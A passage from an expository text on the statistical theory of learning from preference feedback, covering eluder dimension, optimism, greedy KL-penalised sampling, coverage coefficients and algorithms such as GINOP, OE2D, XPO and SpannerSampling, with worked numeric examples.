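apart from logarithmic factors. Here s is the slope for the best possible pair, which is the best response compared with itself. The difference is 0, so s is 1/4 whatever the range of rewards. As GINOP improves, it compares good responses with one another, much as SE-POPO does by raising the level of its opponent.

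For linear rewards the bound becomes 2d√T + κd³. Its main term, 2d√T, grows at the same rate as the regret with direct scores, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as scores. This conclusion applies to very long runs, because with ten features and S = 5, κd³ is about 22 million and 2d√T doesn't exceed it until after more than a trillion rounds. Still, the bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 2.2 million rounds, compared with 485 million for the bound κd√T.

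In simulations with 30 responses and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than the earlier methods for linear and neural-network rewards. For rewards from a kernel method, one competitor that also avoids the dependence on κ did about as well.

Thirty responses make only 435 pairs, which a computer can check one by one. Texts of 100 word-pieces make about 10^940 ordered pairs, and finding the width of even one pair requires searching the whole confidence set. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient version for general reward classes to future work.

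## Are a small eluder dimension and optimism necessary?

A small eluder dimension is enough for an optimistic learner to succeed. The regret proof doesn't show whether learning must be slow when the dimension is large, or whether another kind of learner could do better. A small change to the class with one rewarded response answers both questions.

We can add one more response, an index, to that class's N texts (about 10^470 of them). If the rewarded text is number i in an agreed list, the index has a reward of exactly 0.1 · i/N. When scores contain no error, a learner can score the index once, work out i and give text i from then on.

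The eluder dimension is still at least N − 1, because the list of texts that gives this bound doesn't include the index. Optimism also does as badly as before, because every untried text has an upper value of 1 and the index has one of at most 0.1. The optimistic learner therefore ignores the index and tries the texts one at a time.

### Why no dimension can settle the matter

In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) proved that the same change undermines every dimension with "finite character", a very general property. A dimension has finite character if, whenever it is at least d, one can prove this using only the values that finitely many functions take on finitely many responses. The VC dimension and the eluder dimension both have this property.

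The proof starts with any class whose dimension is at least d and goes as follows.

1. Take the finite set of responses that proves the dimension is at least d, and pick a response x₀ outside it.
2. In every reward function, replace the reward of x₀ with a number that encodes which of the other responses that function ranks first.
3. The dimension is still at least d, because no value on the original set has changed.
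4. The learner scores x₀, decodes the name of a response and scores that one too. One of the two must be the best, since the named response beats everything except possibly x₀.

So two queries are enough, however large d is. The construction needs exact scores and at least as many possible reward values as there are responses.

A dimension characterises learnability only if a large value means that learning takes many queries and a small value means that few are enough. The theorem rules out the first condition, but it doesn't affect guarantees that assume a small eluder dimension.

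Noise makes the single index useless. Neighbouring positions on the list differ in reward by about 10^-471, so telling them apart would take about 10^941 scores if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Brukhim and colleagues show that some classes can be learned with one query when scores are exact, but can't be learned at all under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.

An index can still work with noisy scores if it is spread over more responses. In binary, i has 1,561 digits, so we can add 1,561 responses, each with a reward of 0.5 or 0 depending on one digit. About 77 noisy scores per digit, or 120,000 in all, identify the rewarded text with a probability of 99 per cent. The eluder dimension is still at least N − 1, and the optimistic learner still ignores the new responses, because their reward is at most 0.5 and the rewarded text's is 1.

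A small number of queries doesn't guarantee a short computation either. Brukhim and colleagues constructed a class in which two queries always suffice to find the best response, but no algorithm can find it in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Fitting a function to the data is easy in this class, so the hard part is deciding what to query.

With exact scores, the standard axioms of set theory sometimes don't determine whether a class is learnable. Brukhim and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hanneke and Yang, who found a class whose learnability depends on the size of the continuum, which those axioms leave undecided.

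### Prompts in the worst order

Something like the eluder dimension is unavoidable when an adversary chooses the order of the prompts. Suppose prompts come in 1,000 levels of difficulty and the learner can give a short or a long answer. The short answer is always worth 0.5. The long answer is worth 0.4 below some unknown threshold and 0.6 from that threshold up. The prompts arrive in order of difficulty, with many at each level, and the threshold is above all 1,000 levels, so the long answer is never better.

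Scores for long answers at the easy levels don't rule out that long answers become better at the next level. A learner that wants to avoid a large loss in that case has to test the long answer at every level. The gap between the two answers, Δ, is 0.1 here. The learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² noisy tests per level, and each test adds Δ to the loss, so the total loss over 1,000 levels is on the order of 1,000/Δ, or 10,000. If the same prompts arrive in random order, AdaCB's bound θ_val · A · log|F| / Δ is only about 280, ignoring constants and further logarithms, because θ_val is at most 2 for cut-offs.

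Foster and colleagues turned this into a general lower bound in their 2020 paper on contextual bandits. They define a weak form of the eluder dimension that counts prompts instead of prompt–response pairs. It is the length of the longest list of prompts in which each prompt has a rival reward function that nearly matches the true one for every response to the earlier prompts, but ranks a wrong response to the current prompt first by a clear margin.

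Suppose the best response always has a reward at least Δ higher than any other. Then any algorithm whose regret is reasonably low across the whole class has regret at least on the order of this weak dimension divided by Δ on some sequence of prompts. Foster and colleagues also tightened the analysis of the optimistic algorithm, showing that its regret is at most on the order of the eluder dimension times log|F|/Δ.

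This lower bound applies only to learners that aim for regret logarithmic in the number of rounds. For random prompts, AdaCB achieves the weaker regret bound √(AT log|F|) however large the eluder dimension is. The weak dimension also can't exceed 1 for a single prompt, because a reward function that nearly matches the true one on that prompt can't also rank a wrong response first by a clear margin. The theorem therefore gives no useful lower bound for finding one good text among 10^470.

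### Where optimism fails outright

Qin and Zhang (2026) point out in *Taming the Monster Every Context* that for general reward classes, an optimistic learner's regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with two responses and random prompts.

Suppose there are a million equally likely prompts. A safe response is always worth 0.5. The learner knows that a risky response is worth 0, except possibly on one unknown prompt, where it would be worth 1. In fact, no such prompt exists. Each time a new prompt arrives, the risky response could still be worth 1, so the optimistic learner tries it and loses 0.5. In 100,000 rounds, it sees about 95,000 different prompts and loses about 47,600. AdaCB's rate for the same problem is about 1,700. The optimistic learner loses so much because it explores on every new prompt, even though each prompt is so rare that an error on it would hardly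 matter.

Qin and Zhang's method, OE2D, doesn't use upper values. For each prompt, it looks for a distribution over responses whose predicted rewards are high and whose scores are informative about every response that could be the best. They measure how informative the scores are by how much two reward functions can differ on a possible best response if they nearly agree on responses drawn from the distribution. This approach extends both inverse gap weighting and optimal designs to other reward classes. OE2D refits its reward function only about log T times in T rounds, and it has small regret for several kinds of reward class with many responses, including those with a small eluder dimension for each prompt.

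### A number that does characterise learnability

Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, found a quantity that determines whether a class is learnable from noisy scores. Suppose a learner must choose a distribution p over responses before seeing any data, and then draws responses from p. The fractional covering number is

N_frac(Δ) = min over p of max over f in F of 1 / P(a response drawn from p is within Δ of the best under f).

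N_frac(Δ) is therefore the average number of draws needed to hit a nearly optimal response, for the best choice of p and the worst reward function. Chen and colleagues prove that a class is learnable in a finite number of rounds exactly when N_frac(Δ) is finite for every Δ > 0. Their result is compatible with the result about the continuum because the latter relies on exact scores.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the number of rounds T needed to bring the average loss down to Δ satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

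log N_frac(2Δ) ≤ T ≤ N_frac(Δ/2) / Δ².

The upper bound is natural because the learner can draw about N_frac candidates from p and compare them. The lower bound holds because a noisy score carries limited information, and identifying one of N_frac possibilities takes about log N_frac units of information.

The two bounds are exponentially far apart, and Chen and colleagues show that neither can improve if it depends on N_frac alone. In the class with one rewarded text, N_frac is N for every Δ below 1, so the lower bound is about 1,080 rounds and the upper bound is above 10^470. The search takes a number of rounds near the upper bound. Adding the 1,561 digit responses leaves N_frac at N for Δ below 0.5, but the learner then needs only around 100,000 scores. For texts of limited length, N_frac is finite because it can't exceed the number of texts. Every reward class on such texts therefore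 counts as learnable, including those that no one could learn in practice.

Chen and colleagues narrow the gap by adding the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard it is to explore. Suppose the learner has an estimate f̄ of the reward function and draws responses from a distribution p. An adversary then picks the true function f from those whose root mean square difference from f̄ under p is at most ε. The coefficient is the lowest average loss the learner can guarantee by choosing p. It is large if the learner can't find responses that are both good under f̄ and informative about the alternatives.

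Let T_DEC be 1/ε² for the largest ε at which this coefficient is at most Δ. If the class contains the average of any two of its functions, and some regularity conditions hold, the number of rounds is at least the larger of T_DEC and log N_frac and at most their product, again up to constants and logarithmic factors. For linear rewards with d features, T_DEC is of order d/Δ² and log N_frac is of order d, so their product is d²/Δ², which is the correct rate. None of these bounds involves the eluder dimension.

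### Greedy sampling with a penalty

A greedy learner fits a reward function and acts as if it were correct. Without a penalty, this can fail badly, because the learner may settle on a mediocre response and never try a better one. However, developers of language models usually penalise a policy for moving away from the base model. The objective is then

average reward − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the base model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. A larger η means a weaker penalty.

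*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses a simple learner for this objective, one that uses no bonus or confidence set. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the base model, and a person picks the better one. The learner then fits a reward function R̂ by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that would be optimal if R̂ were true.

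The penalty makes this learner explore. For any reward function f, the optimal policy chooses response a with probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(ηf(a)). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of this probability to π₀(a) is between e^(−η) and e^η. With η = 1, every response keeps at least 37 per cent of its original probability, so the policy still produces responses that the learner wrongly considers worthless. The proof uses the same limit to bound the error under any candidate policy by e^η times the error under the base model, from which the learner always draws its second response.

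The resulting regret is at most on the order of

e^η · E · log(|F|T/δ),

where E is a version of the eluder dimension for reward differences and δ is the failure probability. The paper proves the same rate for preferences that don't come from any reward function, with a Nash equilibrium in place of the best policy. Earlier methods needed optimism to reach this rate under the Bradley–Terry model.

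Greedy sampling therefore removes the need for optimism, but the eluder dimension remains in the bound. A small eluder dimension isn't always necessary for low regret. In the class with one rewarded text, with a uniform base model and η = 1, the optimal policy gives the rewarded text only about 2.7 times its original probability. That policy improves the objective by less than 2/N per round, so a learner that kept the base model would have almost no regret, even though the eluder dimension E in the bound is about 10^470.

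In this example, the penalty also changes the task. With a small η, the learner can succeed greedily because it no longer has to find a text that the base model almost never writes. The optimal policy gives the rewarded text a probability of one half only when e^η is about N, or η is about 1,082, and the factor e^η in the bound is then about 10^470.

The number of comparisons needed also rises steeply with η when the learner must use a fixed dataset. The paper's guarantee for Bradley–Terry comparisons requires about 222,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 3.3 billion at η = 5, given a million reward functions, data drawn from the base model, a 1 per cent chance of failure and a target error of 0.01.

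The paper's experiments are simulations with six actions and η = 1, not tests on language models. Greedy and optimistic sampling converged at similar rates, but greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, found that the result holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only the KL penalty. A strongly convex penalty curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function. With such a penalty, the loss in a round is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. Without one, the analysis shows only that the loss is at most proportional to the error itself.

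For preferences that depend on d features, Lee and colleagues prove that greedy sampling has a regret of order ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min. This removes the factor e^η, but the proof now assumes that the features of the available responses cover every direction, and C_min measures how well they do so. With ten features, the factor d⁴ is 10,000.

### Coverage and the amount of feedback

Whether a penalised learner can find good responses depends heavily on how often the base model already writes them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this by the coverage coefficient,

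C_cov = max over x and a of π*(a | x) / π₀(a | x),

where π* is the policy that maximises the penalised reward. They write the penalty weight as β, which equals 1/η and has nothing to do with the margin of a confidence set. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β).

Coverage connects low average error to good choices. If a fitted reward function has an average absolute error of 0.001 on the base model's responses, its average error on the responses of π* is at most 0.001 · C_cov. If C_cov is 20, this bound is 0.02, which is small enough to be useful.

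Online DPO collects data passively. It repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, gets feedback on them and updates the policy. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound on the feedback it needs, on the order of the smaller of C_cov and exp(R_max/β), even with few features. For example, suppose the only good response has a probability of one in a million under the base model, R_max is 1 and β is 0.05. The optimal policy gives this response almost every time, so C_cov is about a million. The learner has no evidence that the response is good until it appears in a sample, which usually takes hundreds of thousands of pairs.

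*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced XPO, which makes online DPO optimistic by changing one line of its objective. The extra term lowers the probability that the new policy gives to responses drawn from a comparison policy, such as the base model. To see why this is optimistic, let π_f be the policy that would be optimal if the reward function were f, and let V_f(x) be its penalised reward on prompt x. The formula for the optimal policy gives

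β log( π_f(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) = f(x, a) − V_f(x).

A lower average log-probability on the base model's responses means a higher V_f relative to the base model's average reward under f. The extra term therefore favours reward functions under which the learner could improve greatly on the base model, as long as they fit the comparisons. The learner never has to compute a confidence set.

For policies based on d features, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the best penalised reward, whatever the coverage. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. XPO can need far fewer comparisons than online DPO when C_cov is large. But the extra term makes the objective non-convex, and Foster and colleagues note that no one knows how to minimise it in polynomial time, even when there are few responses.

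### Coverage and running time

Foster and colleagues then asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this much computation. In their model, a learner can obtain responses only by sampling. It specifies a prompt and a set of weights, and receives a response from the corresponding policy together with that response's features. It has no access to the features of responses it hasn't sampled.

They prove that the number of samples must, in the worst case, be at least on the order of the smallest of

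exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)) and C_cov,

unless the learner gets feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, the first two numbers are both about 7 × 10^10, so for any coverage coefficient below that, the learner needs on the order of C_cov samples.

The hard case has one prompt and one hidden response with a high reward. A policy is unlikely to produce that response unless its weights point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can either search through directions, which takes exponentially many attempts in d, or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears.

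Learning from little feedback therefore doesn't require good coverage, but learning in a reasonable time does. The distinction matters because feedback may require a person, while a computer can generate samples quickly. If the base model writes a good response once in a million attempts, drawing a million samples may be feasible. If it does so once in 10^20 attempts, no algorithm in this setting can find the response in practice, whatever exploration strategy it uses.

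### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs little feedback and a number of samples polynomial in C_cov. It has two phases.

1. For each of many prompts, draw many pairs of responses from the base model. Request feedback on a pair only if the difference between its features points in a direction that the pairs chosen so far leave uncertain.
2. Repeatedly fit a reward function to all the feedback, draw responses from a policy based on it, and request feedback on those. When computing this policy, ignore the predicted reward difference wherever the first phase left too much uncertainty.

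The first phase follows the same principle as CAL, with the base model's responses as the inputs. The number of feedback requests depends on d and the required accuracy but not on the number of pairs drawn, so the learner can cover rarer responses by drawing more samples without asking for more feedback.

In the second phase, the learner uses rejection sampling. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that grows with its predicted reward, which takes about C_cov draws per accepted response. The learner ignores uncertain predictions, which keeps the number of draws from growing much larger when the fitted rewards are wrong. The first phase makes uncertain predictions rare for the responses that π* would give.

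For rewards between 0 and 1, ten features and β = ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows about 10,000 requests for feedback and 10^10 · C_cov samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. That many requests is practical, but drawing so many samples isn't, even with excellent coverage. The finished policy also needs about C_cov draws from the base model for each prompt it answers.

That last drawback is hard to avoid. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that explores only with policies of the assumed form, as XPO does, can't both use little feedback and run in polynomial time. This result doesn't apply to SpannerSampling because its rejection sampling produces policies outside that form.

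Exploring a text piece by piece can reduce the running time if a model that writes one piece at a time can represent the optimal policy, because the running time then depends on coverage for single pieces. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of the right piece at each of 100 positions, C_cov is 2^100, or about 10^30, for the whole text but 2 for each piece.

### Does passive learning improve its own coverage?

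The lower bound for online DPO describes how much feedback the learner needs before it makes progress. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens afterwards. Each update brings the policy closer to π*, so its next batch of responses covers π* better and gives more information. This makes the next update more accurate, even without an exploration bonus.

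They measure coverage through features instead of individual texts, which can give a much smaller coefficient C. If the batches are large enough relative to C, online DPO reaches an error of ε with on the order of C · log(1/ε) comparisons. A learner that takes all its data from the base model needs on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, these are about 46,000 and 100 million.

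The logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because any method needs on the order of 1/ε² noisy comparisons to estimate a reward difference to within ε. Online sampling avoids multiplying this number by C. The base model's poor coverage still increases the number of comparisons needed, but only in the first batch.

Kim and colleagues also propose using an optimal design, computed from the features before training starts, to choose some of the pairs. This removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds of data collection. For text, however, the learner would have to know the features of responses that the base model rarely generates. The sampling model of Foster and colleagues rules this out.

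Another option, considered by Qin and Zhang, is for the learner to compete only with policies whose probabilities are at most 1/h times those of a base distribution. For a finite class, known methods keep the regret against such policies on the order of √(T log|F| / h), with no dependence on the eluder dimension or the number of responses. With 1/h = 1,000, a million reward functions and ten million rounds, this is about 3.7 per cent of the largest possible regret. The learner still won't find a text that the base model writes once in 10^20 attempts, but missing it no longer counts towards the regret.

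The measured advantage of optimism on language models is much smaller than the theoretical one. In the SE-POPO experiments, XPO beat iterative DPO by only 0.6 percentage points under the training judge and 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. The theory would predict a small difference if the model already wrote good answers to such prompts fairly often, and Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pretrained models had good coverage for the tasks tested. The exponential advantage should appear only on tasks where the base model almost never succeeds, and the running-time bound implies that exploration is also slow on those tasks.
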